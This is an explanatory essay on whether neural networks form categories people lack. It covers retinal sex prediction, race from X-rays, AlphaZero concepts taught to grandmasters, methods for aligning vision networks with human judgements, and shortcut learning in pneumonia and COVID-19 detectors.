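When a network groups things differently from people, its grouping can still be correct. Before 1900, doctors had no concept of a blood group and could not explain why some transfusions killed patients. With the right measurements, a network might have learned to predict which transfusions would be fatal. It would have been using a real difference between people's blood that doctors had not yet identified.

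### The Actually Smart Hans problem

Boge describes an "Actually Smart Hans" problem, in which a network uses features that keep working on new data, but people have no concept that would let them understand its success. Clever Hans the horse, by contrast, relied on a cue that disappeared when his questioner did not know the answer. Boge thinks the problem arises when the network's features are hard or impossible for people to recognise, occur throughout a large and complex set of data, and are very useful for prediction. Scientists would then have accurate predictions but could not explain them or build theories on them.

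Physicists have been in a similar position. In 1888, Johannes Rydberg published a formula for the wavelengths of light that atoms emit. It worked well, but nobody knew why until Niels Bohr explained it 25 years later with concepts that Rydberg did not have.

One of Boge's examples shows why a network's discovery could be hard to interpret. A network called SciNet received the past positions of a simulated pendulum and had to predict its later ones, passing all its information through three units. One unit's activity matched the pendulum's damping, which is how quickly it slows down, and another's matched its spring constant. The third was barely active. The researchers could recognise the two quantities because they already knew them and could plot the units' activity against them. For a system that nobody understands, they would not know which quantities to plot the activity against.

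Boge also thinks the problem is worse if networks have only stand-ins for concepts, because a network that lacks the concept itself probably can't explain it.

### Green and grue

A pattern can fit all the evidence so far and still lead to wrong predictions. The philosopher Nelson Goodman showed this with an invented word, "grue". A thing is grue if it is green before a certain time, say the start of 2050, or blue after it. Every emerald anyone has examined was green, so it was also grue. The evidence fits "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" equally well, but the first predicts green emeralds in 2051 and the second predicts blue ones.

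The date in the definition of "grue" is not a good reason to reject it, because someone who grew up with "grue" and its partner "bleen" (blue before 2050 or green after) would need a date to define green: "grue before 2050, but bleen afterwards". They would think our word was the artificial one. Goodman concluded that we prefer "green" only because we have always used it.

A test set can fit more than one rule, just as the emeralds examined before 2050 do. If every wolf in the test set stands on snow, the results cannot show whether a network has learned a rule that will work for wolves in other settings.

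W. V. Quine thought evolution gave us a better reason than habit to trust the groupings that seem natural to us. Our ancestors survived partly because they noticed similarities that were useful for prediction, so these groupings often match natural kinds. A natural kind, such as gold, is a group whose members are alike for some underlying reason, so what we learn about some of them usually holds for the rest. But Quine expected mature sciences to gradually replace our inborn sense of similarity with whatever groupings worked best in their theories.

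In *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction*, Buckner suggests that networks may give science a different starting point. Evolution shaped which similarities people notice, but not which ones networks detect, so networks may find useful groupings that people would never consider. The fragile patterns behind many adversarial examples are candidates for such groupings, since networks can use them to label new photographs correctly.

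Boge is more doubtful about the fragile patterns. He imagines a fugitive who gets past a police officer by wearing a little make-up. It would be contrived to say that the officer has an alien concept of the fugitive, and Boge thinks it is just as contrived to say that a network has alien concepts when a tiny change to a picture reverses its answer.

### Patterns that come from the instrument

Buckner argues that a useful pattern can also be an artefact. Artefacts are repeatable, unlike random noise, but they arise from the interaction between the world and the instrument or method used to study it, so they are not plain facts about the object.

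For instance, the pitch of a train's horn seems to drop as the train passes because of the Doppler effect. Someone who didn't know about the effect would wrongly conclude that the horn itself had changed, but weather forecasters who understand it use it to measure how fast rain is moving.

Calculations can produce artefacts too. Engineers often describe a signal as a sum of smooth waves. If the signal jumps suddenly from 0 to 1, the sum overshoots to about 1.09 before it settles. This overshoot, called the Gibbs phenomenon, gets narrower with more waves but never disappears. It reliably shows where the jump is, so it could help someone time a heartbeat, but it would mislead someone who needs the exact voltage to set a pacemaker.

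A network also transforms its input many times, so some of the patterns it uses may be like the overshoot. They could predict the label well and still lead to false conclusions about the object. Buckner therefore wants researchers to work out which network designs produce which artefacts. Researchers have already done this for image generators, tracing faint checkerboards in some generators' pictures to the way the pictures were enlarged.

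Another strategy is to train very different networks on the same data and see which patterns they all use. A pattern that appears in only one design is probably an artefact of that design. Agreement is weaker evidence that a pattern is real, because the networks may share the design choice that produces it, and nobody knows in advance which choices to vary.

### Sex in photographs of the retina

The best-known medical example is telling a person's sex from the retina, the light-sensitive tissue at the back of the eye. Eye doctors have looked at retinas since the 1850s without realising that this was possible. In 2018, Ryan Poplin and colleagues reported that a network could do it with an AUROC of 0.97. The AUROC is the probability that the network gives a higher "male" score to a randomly chosen man than to a randomly chosen woman, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

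Dieck, Ibarra and colleagues (2020) noted in *Factors in Color Fundus Photographs That Can Be Used by Humans* that nobody had yet replicated the result. Korot, Pontikos and colleagues (2021) came close to it in *Predicting sex from retinal fundus photographs using automated deep learning*. They were doctors who used a commercial tool that required no programming to train a network on photographs from 84,743 people in UK Biobank, a large health study. On people it had not seen, the network had an AUROC of 0.93 and an accuracy of 86.5%.

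The network may have been right in one case that was counted as an error. The person's recorded sex differed from their genetic sex, and the network's answer matched the genetic one. A single case is weak evidence, but it shows how a network's answer can differ from a human label because the label is wrong.

Korot and colleagues then tested the network on 252 photographs from Moorfields Eye Hospital in London, taken with a different model of camera. Accuracy fell to 78.6%. Most of the drop seems to be due to disease, because accuracy was 85.4% for eyes with a healthy fovea, the centre of the retina, and 69.4% for the others. Munk, Kurmann and colleagues (2021), in *Assessment of patient specific information in the wild on fundus photography*, trained networks on a more mixed group of patients and got an AUROC of 0.80. The result therefore extends beyond UK Biobank, but accuracy depends considerably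 on who the patients are.

Researchers have since identified some of the differences. *Three-year changes in sex judgment using color fundus parameters* describes an earlier study of young adults in which a simple statistical model predicted sex with an AUROC of 0.78. The model used only measurements doctors already knew, such as the angles of blood vessels and the colour around the optic disc, where the optic nerve leaves the eye. Women's retinas had higher green and blue intensities, and their optic discs were more oval.

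*Artificial intelligence, explainability, and the scientific method* went further by using a network to teach doctors. The researchers trained a network to tell men from women in pictures of the retina, then formed hypotheses from the parts of the pictures that influenced it, and verified five of them. In men's eyes, the blood vessels were longer in total, had more nodes and more branches, and covered more of one upper part of the retina, and the area around the optic disc was darker. The researchers then taught 26 ophthalmologists to look for these differences. Before the training, the ophthalmologists did no better than chance, and no better than 31 people without expertise. Afterwards, their scores were 2.63 standard deviations higher, a very large effect.

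The retina therefore began as a plausible example of Boge's problem but is becoming a weaker one. Doctors can now see some of the differences between male and female retinas, though the measurements they know do not fully account for the best networks' performance.

### Race in X-rays

Neural networks can predict a patient's self-reported race from an X-ray, which radiologists cannot do. Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues (*AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*, 2022) found AUROCs of 0.91 to 0.99, including on images from hospitals that had not supplied the training data.

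The researchers checked several obvious explanations. Body-mass index alone predicted race with an AUROC of only 0.55, and the patients' diseases alone predicted it with 0.61, so neither could account for the result. The networks also predicted race well from images filtered so heavily that radiologists could no longer recognise them as X-rays.

These checks make it unlikely that the network uses the suspected cues, but they cannot rule out a cue that nobody suspected, such as a difference in how hospitals take or process the pictures. Self-reported race is also a social category, and people with the same ancestry may report it differently in different countries. Even if the cue is in the body, it would be a physical feature that correlates with how people report their race, not a biological kind called race.

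In both medical cases, people supplied the category and lacked only the cue. A network that never learned from human labels is a sensible place to look for a category that people lack altogether.

### What four grandmasters learned from AlphaZero

AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself, without seeing any human games, and became stronger than any person. In *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022) showed that it still developed many representations that correspond to human chess concepts. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) looked for concepts that people did not have.

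They treated a concept as a direction in the activity of one of AlphaZero's layers. Before it moves, AlphaZero explores many possible continuations. The researchers compared the one it chose with weaker ones that it rejected, and looked for a direction *v* that was at least as strong throughout the chosen continuation:

minimise ‖*v*‖₁ such that *v* · *z*ₜ⁺ ≥ *v* · *z*ₜ⁻ for every step *t*.

Here, *z*ₜ⁺ is the layer's activity at step *t* of the chosen continuation, and *z*ₜ⁻ is its activity at the same step of a rejected one. ‖*v*‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of the numbers in *v*, and keeping it small favours directions that involve few units. When a plan works by preventing something, the inequality is reversed.

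This produced many candidates, some of them familiar or useful in only one position. Schut and colleagues filtered them in two ways:

- **Can another network learn it?** They took an earlier version of AlphaZero that rarely found the right moves for a concept, trained it on some examples and tested it on others. This step removed 97.6% of the candidates.
- **Is it new?** They kept a concept only if patterns from AlphaZero's games reconstructed its direction better than patterns from grandmasters' games did. This removed another 27.1% of those remaining.

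Together, the filters would leave about 17 of every 1,000 candidates. The test for newness is indirect, though, because a grandmaster may know an idea that rarely comes up in human games.

Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, then tried to solve puzzles based on the concepts. Next, they studied AlphaZero's solutions. Finally, they tried new puzzles based on the same concepts. Nobody told them what the concepts were. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

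| Grandmaster | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Altogether, they solved 25% of the puzzles before studying AlphaZero's solutions and 47% afterwards. They improved on 8 of the 13 concepts, stayed level on 3 and got worse on 2.

In one puzzle, the grandmaster moved a bishop to a natural square. AlphaZero first moved the bishop two squares further, which provoked Black into advancing a pawn, and then retreated the bishop to the square the grandmaster had chosen. The advanced pawn left Black's king exposed, so White could later give up the queen for a bishop and a knight and still have the better position. Without that pawn move, the sacrifice would have lost. The grandmaster solved none of the four puzzles for this concept before the training and two after it.

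The results are encouraging, but they do not show that the grandmasters learned the particular concepts. As Schut and colleagues acknowledge, the grandmasters may simply have learned to look for stranger moves. When the researchers taught the earlier version of AlphaZero, the concept examples worked better than random positions from AlphaZero's games, but the researchers did not make this comparison with the grandmasters. They also admit that it is hard to say exactly what the puzzles for a concept have in common, so some of the concepts may be loose collections of good ideas.

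Other chess networks may also move away from human concepts. In *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025) studied a transformer that plays at grandmaster level. Its early layers encoded ideas such as control of the centre with up to 85% accuracy, but its deeper layers managed only 50 to 65%. We can't tell from this drop whether new concepts have replaced the human ones.

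### Do people need new words?

The grandmasters learned from examples because nobody could put the concepts into words. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025), in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, argue that people should invent words for such cases. They assume that people and machines divide up the world differently, and that a familiar word hides the difference. For example, researchers found a unit whose activity tracked whether a text was positive or negative, and called it the "sentiment neuron". A new name would have reminded people that it probably differs from what they mean by sentiment. People could also combine new words with old ones, for example to ask for an answer that is good in the machine's sense, but short.

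One method adds a word to a language model's vocabulary and trains only the list of numbers that represents it, leaving the rest of the model unchanged. In one experiment, researchers had the model Gemma score its own answers, then trained a word for whatever the high-scoring answers had in common. When they used the word to ask for "extremely" good answers, Gemma scored the results 3.8 out of 5 on average. When they asked for the opposite, the average was 3.2. The word had some effect, but we can learn little from this difference about what Gemma counts as good.

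Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim discuss several objections, including that machines' concepts will come to match ours as models grow. They reply that adversarial examples will probably persist and that machines with superhuman abilities will have more concepts we lack. Another objection is that a full map of a network's workings would make new words unnecessary. They answer that biologists have mapped every connection in the nervous system of a small worm and still do not understand it well.

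The objection that existing words are enough is harder to dismiss, because people can describe almost anything if they use enough words. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim concede this but say that long descriptions are clumsy, as it would be to describe a house each time without the word "house". In a later paper, *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025) tested how well descriptions work. They trained new words for seven simple properties of answers, such as being short or flattering. On average, a new word moved the model 92% of the way from its usual behaviour to the target. When they replaced each new word with the model's own plain English description of it, the description moved the model 83% of the way, so ordinary language did nearly as well.

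Some of the model's synonyms were odd, such as "lack" for a word that meant "in a single sentence". Asking for "a lack answer" did shorten its answers, from an average of 42.9 sentences to 15.8, and it also worked on a different model. No person would guess that "lack" means "brief", but the concept itself, brevity, is an ordinary human one.

People chose all seven properties, so the study does not show that a new word can convey something people have never thought of. A name can also make loosely related things look like a single thing, which is a real risk with the chess concepts. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim agree that referring to a concept is not the same as understanding it.

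### How to tell a discovery from a shortcut

Testing a network on independently collected data can reveal whether it relies on patterns that exist in only one collection. The retinal and X-ray networks both passed this test, though not always with the same accuracy. But the test can miss misleading patterns that occur everywhere. For example, if men at every hospital tended to sit slightly differently at the camera, a network could identify sex from the resulting change in lighting rather than from the retina itself.

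Causal tests, in which researchers remove a suspected feature and see whether the network still succeeds, can rule out more. Boge describes a study that did this with simulated particle collisions, some of which involved a new particle. The researchers reweighted the data so that the particle's mass no longer distinguished those collisions from the rest. In the simpler of two versions, the network's performance fell to the level of guessing, so it must have been using information about mass. But as with the pendulum, the test required a concept that physicists already had.

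Such a test shows what the network uses, but not why the feature goes with the label. Researchers have to study the world to find out why. This is relatively easy in chess, because anyone can play out a surprising plan against a strong program and see whether it works. But nobody can change a person's sex to see what happens to the retina, so doctors would need other evidence, such as a biological explanation for the longer blood vessels.

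A category is also easier to test if people can learn it, because they can then check it against everything else they know. But people can learn categories that are not real, as they would if they were taught to call any animal on snow a wolf. A category that people fail to learn may still be real, because it may depend on more details than anyone can keep in mind.

Natural kinds are useful for many purposes, so another test of a category is whether it helps with anything besides the task that produced it. If we know that something is gold, we know its colour and how it melts and conducts electricity. Calling an emerald grue tells us nothing useful beyond the fact that it has been green so far. There is some evidence that the chess concepts pass this test. When Schut and colleagues trained the earlier version of AlphaZero on examples of one concept, it also got better at choosing moves in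 random positions, and it improved more there than it did after training on random positions.

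## Can training bring a network's categories closer to ours?

Ordinary training rewards a network for giving the right label, regardless of how it does so. A network can therefore do well without grouping things as people do. Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues (2024) found in *Aligning Machine and Human Visual Representations across Abstraction Levels* that a standard vision transformer represented lizards as closer to some plants and fruits than to other animals. The lizards and plants had similar textures, colours or backgrounds. Researchers have tried to bring networks closer to people by changing what training rewards, what a network has to predict before the label, or which pictures it learns from.

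### Teaching a network which things are alike

People can tell a network which things are alike, but training a large network takes far more judgements than anyone could collect. Muttenthaler and colleagues, whose paper later appeared in *Nature*, used a modest collection to generate a huge one:

1. **Make a teacher.** They took a large version of SigLIP and fitted its representations to the human odd-one-out choices for the THINGS objects. The fit replaces each picture's representation *x* with *Wx* + *b*, using the same weights *W* and *b* for every picture. A penalty keeps *W* close to a simple rescaling, so that pictures with very similar representations stay together. Agreement with people's choices rose from 44.2% to 61.7%, where disagreement among people limits any system to about 66.7%.
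2. **Generate judgements.** They sorted about 1.3 million ImageNet pictures into clusters by the teacher's representations. They then drew 10 million triplets, each with two pictures from one cluster and one from another, and recorded the probability the teacher gave to each possible choice.
3. **Train the students.** They adjusted other networks until their similarities gave nearly the same probabilities. Another penalty kept the students' weights close to their original values, to preserve what they had already learned.

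To test the students, the researchers collected new odd-one-out choices from 473 people. The networks had the most trouble when the three pictures came from very different categories. The table shows how often three of the networks matched the majority choice on such triplets, where chance is 33%. The middle column shows students that copied a teacher not fitted to human choices.

| Network | Before | Copying the unfitted teacher | Copying the fitted teacher |
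|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B | 36.1% | 56.2% | 67.7% |
| DINOv2 | 57.4% | 49.4% | 68.6% |
| SigLIP (smaller version) | 46.9% | 51.7% | 68.5% |

A person's answer matched the majority answer of the others only 61.9% of the time, so these networks now predict the majority answer better than a typical person does. Copying the unfitted teacher helped less and even made DINOv2 worse, which shows that the human data mattered. The student networks also became uncertain about the triplets that people took longest to answer. When all three pictures came from the same category, the gains were smaller, and one network did not improve.

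The training also made the networks more useful. When each class had only one labelled example, accuracy rose in 32 of 40 combinations of network and dataset. Accuracy also rose under distribution shift, such as when networks learned "dog" from some breeds and were tested on others. On ImageNet-A, a collection of natural photographs that networks tend to misclassify, accuracy rose by 5.6 percentage points on average.

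However, most of the improvement with one example per class came from copying a strong network, since students of a teacher that had not been fitted to human judgements improved nearly as much. Fitting the teacher to those judgements added a small further gain in 80 of 110 comparisons. Human judgements may matter more for the breed tests, because even the large SigLIP from which the researchers had made the teacher improved on those tests, and it had no stronger network to copy.

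### Rewarding attention to the regions people use

A more direct way to stop a network from relying on snow is to penalise it when the snow affects its answer. Fel, Felipe and colleagues (2022) did this in *Harmonizing the object recognition strategies of deep neural networks with humans*, using data from an online game in which players marked the parts of a picture they thought most useful for recognising the object. The game had produced maps of these parts for 196,499 ImageNet pictures.

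The network's counterpart to such a map is a gradient, which measures how much the score for a label would change if each pixel changed slightly. Fel and colleagues compared the two kinds of map for 84 networks. The best network's maps matched people's maps only 38% as well as people's maps matched each other. The most accurate networks generally matched people's maps less well than some older, less accurate networks did.

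Their method, the neural harmonizer, adds a term to the loss:

loss = classification error + λ · (difference between the network's map and people's map).

The method compares maps of the image regions people marked as important with maps of the regions that affect the network's score. It does this at several levels of blur and considers only regions of above-average importance. If people marked a wolf's head but the network's score depends on the snow, training adjusts the weights so that the score depends more on the head. The method also penalizes large weights, as ordinary training commonly does. With this training, a vision transformer's agreement with people's maps rose from 28.7% to 72.6%, and its ImageNet accuracy rose by 4 points.

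The rise in agreement is unsurprising, because the networks were trained directly to increase it. Fel and colleagues therefore also ran a test that was not part of the training. They gave 199 people about half a second to decide whether a picture showed an animal, with between 1% and 100% of the important pixels visible. As more pixels became visible, the harmonised transformer's accuracy rose much as people's did, while the ordinary transformer needed more of the picture.

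In *Cognitive Alignment At No Cost*, Knights (2026) used records of where people look in pictures to retrain only the attention weights of a vision transformer, which determine how much each patch of a picture draws on the others. The network's attention then matched people's better than that of a control network trained on records paired with the wrong pictures. But when Knights applied an equivalent procedure to a ResNet-50, its maps became less like people's and its ImageNet accuracy fell from 80.3% to 68.7%.

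A network may also rely on the same part of an image as people do but use different features of it. For example, a network that recognizes a dog by its head may be using the shape of the muzzle or just the texture of the fur.

### What adversarial training changes

Adversarial training targets the fragile patterns that people barely use. Instead of minimising the loss on ordinary pictures, it minimises the loss after the worst small change an attacker could make:

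minimise over θ: E[max *L*(*x* + δ, *y*; θ)],

where θ stands for the network's weights, *L* is the loss, and the maximum is over all allowed changes δ. In practice, each round of training first attacks the pictures and then adjusts the weights to reduce the loss on the attacked versions.

Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) used a simple mathematical model in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* to show why adversarial training can lower ordinary accuracy. Suppose one strong feature agrees with the label 95% of the time, and 10,000 weak features each lean towards the correct label by only 0.03 on average, with random variation that has a standard deviation of 1. Averaging the weak features reduces the standard deviation to 1/√10,000 = 0.01, so the lean of 0.03 is three standard deviations from zero. A classifier that uses this average is right about 99.9% of the time.

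An attacker who can shift every feature by 0.06 turns the lean of 0.03 into −0.03, which makes the same classifier wrong about 99.9% of the time. The strong feature has a value of +1 or −1, so a shift of 0.06 hardly affects it. Adversarial training therefore produces a classifier that uses only the strong feature and is right 95% of the time, with or without an attack. Tsipras and colleagues proved that no classifier can avoid this trade-off in their model. A classifier that is right 99% of the time on ordinary data can be right at most 19% of the time under attack.

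The features that remain after adversarial training seem closer to the ones people use. *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts* (2023) reports that small image changes designed with adversarially trained networks can strongly alter which category people see, while changes designed with ordinary networks do not.

But a network can share some features with people and still draw different boundaries between categories. Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, tested this with four of the best adversarially trained classifiers. They took two classifiers at a time, chose two labels, such as "lion" and "race car", and searched an image generator's possible outputs for pictures that one classifier confidently gave the first label and the other confidently gave the second. Sixty people chose between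 the two labels for the resulting 1,008 pictures.

People agreed with each of the four classifiers on 48.6 to 51.3% of the pictures made so that it and another classifier would disagree. The average had to be about 50%, because a person's choice could match only one of the two. But if one classifier's category boundaries had matched people's, people would have agreed with it on most of its pictures, and none of the four did significantly better than chance. People were not just guessing, since the majority choice of the other people predicted a person's answer about 86% of the time.

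Reznik and colleagues also tested 17 adversarially trained networks that had not been used to make the pictures. On average, these networks agreed with a person 67.3% of the time, while two people agreed with each other 81.3% of the time. The most robust of the 17 agreed with people no more often than the rest. The gap would probably be smaller on ordinary photographs. The study included no ordinarily trained networks for comparison, so adversarial training may have narrowed the gap without closing it.

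Evidence from the brain also suggests the benefit is limited. *Quantifying task-relevant representational similarity using decision variable correlation* (2025) found that adversarially trained networks resembled each other closely but matched macaque visual cortex slightly less well than other networks did.

### Predicting named concepts first

Concept bottleneck models, which Pang Wei Koh and colleagues introduced in 2020, must first predict concepts that people have named and then predict a label. In a bird classifier, for example, the first stage turns a picture into scores for concepts such as "striped belly" and "hooked beak", and the second stage predicts the species from those scores alone. Training penalises errors in both the concepts and the species.

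An expert can then check the reasons for an answer and correct them. If the model gives a high score to "hooked beak" and the expert sees a straight beak, she can lower the score, and the second stage will recalculate the species. However, someone must label the concepts in the training pictures, and the list of concepts must contain enough information to tell the species apart.

If the list of concepts is too short, the model can compensate through leakage, in which the concept scores carry information that their names do not suggest. Suppose two species both have striped bellies, but one usually appears over water and the other over land. The first stage could give "striped belly" a score of 0.99 over water and 0.90 over land. Both scores correctly indicate a striped belly, so the concept would appear to work perfectly. But the second stage could use the background to separate the species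 by checking whether the score is above 0.95.

Leakage also makes corrections unreliable. An expert who sees a striped bird on land might raise the stripes score from 0.90 to 1 because she is certain the bird has stripes. The model would then switch its prediction to the water species, although the bird had not changed.

When both stages train together, the penalty for species errors directly encourages such tricks. Training the first stage on the concepts alone removes that encouragement, but its scores may still happen to differ between species in ways the second stage can use. Rounding every score to 0 or 1 would stop the leak in this example, but the model could then no longer tell the two species apart. Rounding also does not ensure that the first stage detects stripes, because if striped birds usually appear over water, it may be detecting the water instead.

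### Changing what the network learns from

Networks might also become more like people if their training were more like human experience. Newborn babies see only blurred, low-contrast images, which contain little fine texture, so training on similar pictures should push a network towards larger patterns. Two posters in the Vision Sciences Society's *Object Recognition* (2026) session support this idea. In one, Connor Parde reports that training on degraded pictures helps to align convolutional networks with people. In the other, Zejin Lu reports that a "developmental visual diet" makes networks more robust and more reliant on shape. But Cutler and colleagues found that a blur-trained ResNet50 was only slightly less biased towards texture than the standard one, and other training that raised shape bias did little to improve recognition of configural shape.

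Another approach is to make texture useless for the task. Lee, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient task generalization and humanlike face perception*, trained networks on faces that differed only in their geometry. These networks could recognise faces with normal skin and colouring, while networks trained on photographs could hardly recognise faces from geometry alone. The researchers then trained networks to recognise both the person and the emotion in coloured, textured faces. A smile changes a face's geometry but little of its texture, so this task also requires information about shape. Networks trained this way on just four people with varied expressions generalised to new people better than networks given standard training on hundreds of identities. They also mistook one person for another, and one emotion for another, in more human ways.

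The largest improvement came from networks that learned from several views of the same scene. *Human-level 3D shape perception emerges from multi-view learning* (Bonnen, Malik and Kanazawa, 2026) tested VGGT, a transformer that receives pictures taken from different positions and learns, without labels for the objects, to predict how far away each point is and where the camera was. The test showed two views of one object and one view of another, and the task was to find the different object. VGGT had no training on this task, so the researchers inferred its answer from its confidence in its depth predictions, which should be lower when two pictures show different objects.

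On a scale where 0% is chance and 100% is perfect, VGGT scored 83.0% and people 78.9%, a difference too small to be reliable. DINOv2 scored only 28.5%, although VGGT uses it to process each picture before comparing the pictures. VGGT's confidence was lower on the trials that people found harder, and its answer took more layers to stabilize on the trials where people needed more time. Bonnen and colleagues point out that the link between layers and time may only mean that the same trials are hard for both VGGT and people.

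The comparison with DINOv2 favours VGGT because VGGT can compare two pictures point by point, while DINOv2 was judged only on a summary of each picture. Three other multi-view networks did not reach human accuracy, so multi-view training does not guarantee it. The test is also about shape rather than categories. A network that can tell that two pictures show the same chair may still have no category that includes both an armchair and a stool.

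### Does a closer match make a system safer?

Training can make a network agree more with people without making it more accurate when the kind of picture changes. Knights's transformer attended to pictures more as people do, but its accuracy did not improve on corrupted pictures or on ObjectNet, a collection of photographs unlike those in ImageNet. The smaller SigLIP that Muttenthaler and colleagues trained agreed with people much more often than before, but did slightly worse on corrupted pictures and on artistic renderings of objects.

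A network can agree with people's similarity judgements and still classify images poorly. Muttenthaler and colleagues also trained a network from random weights using only the generated judgements. It matched people's odd-one-out choices almost as well as the other students did. But with one labelled example per class, it classified only about 27% of ImageNet pictures correctly, compared with 56% for a SigLIP model of the same size.

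Accuracy can also improve without human judgements. Roder and Schweighofer found on Waterbirds that a few counterexamples can greatly reduce a network's reliance on the background. If we know how the data are likely to shift, collecting counterexamples may take less effort than trying to make the network more human-like in general.

Similarity to humans is also only weakly linked to robustness against adversarial attacks. Hoak, Li and McDaniel (2025), in *Alignment and Adversarial Robustness*, compared 118 networks on 106 tests, many of which measure similarity to human behaviour or to the primate brain. Average similarity to the brain explained at most 13% of the variation in how well networks withstood attacks. Average similarity to human behaviour explained about 7% under the weakest attack and did not reliably predict robustness under stronger ones. Some individual tests predicted robustness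 much better, including ones that measure whether a network relies on shape or texture.

A match can still make a system safer by making its mistakes easier to anticipate. Someone who knows that a network has trouble in fog, as people do, can slow down or check its answers when it is foggy. But a network that fails where people fail is less useful as a second opinion. Suppose a person and a network each miss 10% of the cracks in a batch of aircraft parts. If their errors are independent, only 1% of the cracks will get past both. If they miss the same cracks, 10% will. So high error consistency with people is good evidence of similarity but a disadvantage when the network is there to catch human mistakes.

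### When people's categories are the wrong target

Training a network to match human categories makes sense only if those categories are good predictors of what matters. Death caps look much like some edible mushrooms, which is one reason people get poisoned. Training a network on ordinary judgements of similarity would push it towards treating them as alike, when the most important thing is to tell them apart. Muttenthaler and colleagues acknowledge that human judgement has flaws and contradictions, and that people may differ systematically across cultures, so perfect agreement may not be desirable. Such differences would also mean that there is no single human pattern to match.

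The same problem affects the other methods. Eye doctors did not know that a person's sex could be predicted from the retina until networks did it, so they could not have marked the regions that mattered. Rewarding a network for attending to the regions they chose might have steered it away from the evidence. A bottleneck limited to concepts doctors knew would have lost some accuracy or leaked information beyond those concepts. Adversarial training discards any pattern that a small change can reverse, even if the pattern is a real sign of disease and no one would ever attack the system.

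When human judgements are unreliable, engineers need another standard for training and testing networks, such as a laboratory test for toxins in mushrooms. Networks trained on such results may learn categories that no person uses, and people would have to judge those categories by how well they predict.

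## How have learned categories failed in medicine and driving?

Most experiments so far used photographs of animals and everyday objects, where a wrong label harms nobody. Hospitals and car companies use similar networks for decisions that can injure people. In some of the best-known medical cases, the network had learned a shortcut, like a wolf classifier that relies on snow. In many driving failures, by contrast, the car detected the hazard but the rest of its software responded badly.

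### Pneumonia detectors that recognised the hospital

Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, trained convolutional networks to find pneumonia in chest X-rays. Their 158,323 X-rays came from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), Mount Sinai Hospital in New York, and a network of hospitals in Indiana. They trained on X-rays from the first two sources and kept the Indiana X-rays as an outside test. Pneumonia appeared in 34.2% of the Mount Sinai X-rays, but in only 1.2% of the NIH X-rays and 1.0% of the Indiana X-rays.

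The table shows the AUROC of each network on X-rays it had not seen.

| Training data | NIH | Mount Sinai | Both together | Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.750 | 0.695 | | 0.725 |
| Mount Sinai | 0.717 | 0.802 | | 0.756 |
| Both | 0.733 | 0.805 | 0.931 | 0.815 |

The network scored 0.931 on the combined data, but only 0.733 and 0.805 when the researchers tested it on each hospital separately. The AUROC measures only how often the network scores an X-ray with pneumonia above one without it. In the combined data, about 91% of the X-rays with pneumonia came from Mount Sinai and about 80% of those without it came from the NIH. Ranking every Mount Sinai X-ray above every NIH one, using nothing about the lungs, should therefore score about (0.91 + 0.80) / 2, or 0.86. Zech and colleagues tried this on the test set and got 0.861.

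A network can easily learn to identify the hospital where an X-ray was taken. One trained to do this was right for more than 99.9% of the X-rays from the NIH and Mount Sinai. Its clues included the letters that mark the left or right side of the body.

To find out whether the pneumonia detectors used this information, Zech and colleagues built training sets with 10,000 patients from each hospital and an overall pneumonia rate of 5%. The two hospitals had equal rates in one set, while one had a much higher rate than the other in the rest. The detector trained on equal rates scored about as well on X-rays from Indiana as on new X-rays from the original two hospitals. Training on unequal rates raised the score at the original hospitals and lowered it in Indiana, which is good evidence that the detectors learned to use the hospital as a cue.

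A doctor also considers how common pneumonia is among her patients, but she knows this cannot tell her which of two patients in the same ward is ill. The detector was poor at telling such patients apart, but its high score hid this.

The network trained on data from both hospitals still scored highest of the three in Indiana, so the shortcut did not necessarily make it worse than the alternatives. Its lead could be chance, because only 39 Indiana X-rays showed pneumonia. The researchers built these detectors to study them, and no patient depended on the results.

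### COVID-19 detectors that read the labels on the film

Early in the pandemic, several groups reported networks that could detect COVID-19 in chest X-rays. Many of these groups took their positive and negative examples from different sources. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee reproduced this approach in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* (2020, published in a journal in 2021). Their positive examples were 408 X-rays from the web, mostly cropped from scientific publications, and their negative examples came from the NIH. Any consistent difference between the two sources therefore predicted the diagnosis perfectly.

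The networks did very well on X-rays held back from training but drawn from the same sources, and lost half their predictive performance on X-rays from hospitals around Valencia in Spain. Training on the Spanish X-rays and testing on those from the original sources produced a similar drop, even though all the Spanish images came from one region. Simpler networks did no better. The drop also remained when the researchers counted Spanish patients as positive only if a radiologist had seen signs of COVID-19 in the X-ray, so differences in how the sources defined a case do not explain it.

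DeGrave and colleagues then looked for the cues. Maps of the regions that influenced the answer sometimes highlighted the lungs, but often side markers, arrows and the edges of the picture. To check that these regions mattered, the researchers edited the X-rays. Swapping the side markers of one positive and one negative X-ray multiplied the odds of COVID-19 for the negative one by about a million (a rise of 13.85 in log odds). Swapping random patches of the same size had much less effect. Moving a patient's shoulders to the top of the picture, where they tended to be in the positive examples, multiplied the odds by about 700.

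The networks may also have learned real signs of the disease. When the researchers trained an image generator to make negative X-rays look positive, it changed the cloudiness of the lungs as well as the markers. But DeGrave and colleagues conclude that such signs accounted for only a minority of the networks' performance. Half of that performance carried over to new hospitals, but even some of this half may have come from shortcuts. For example, networks can identify a patient's sex or race from an X-ray at a new hospital, and sex could predict COVID-19 wherever more men than women have it.

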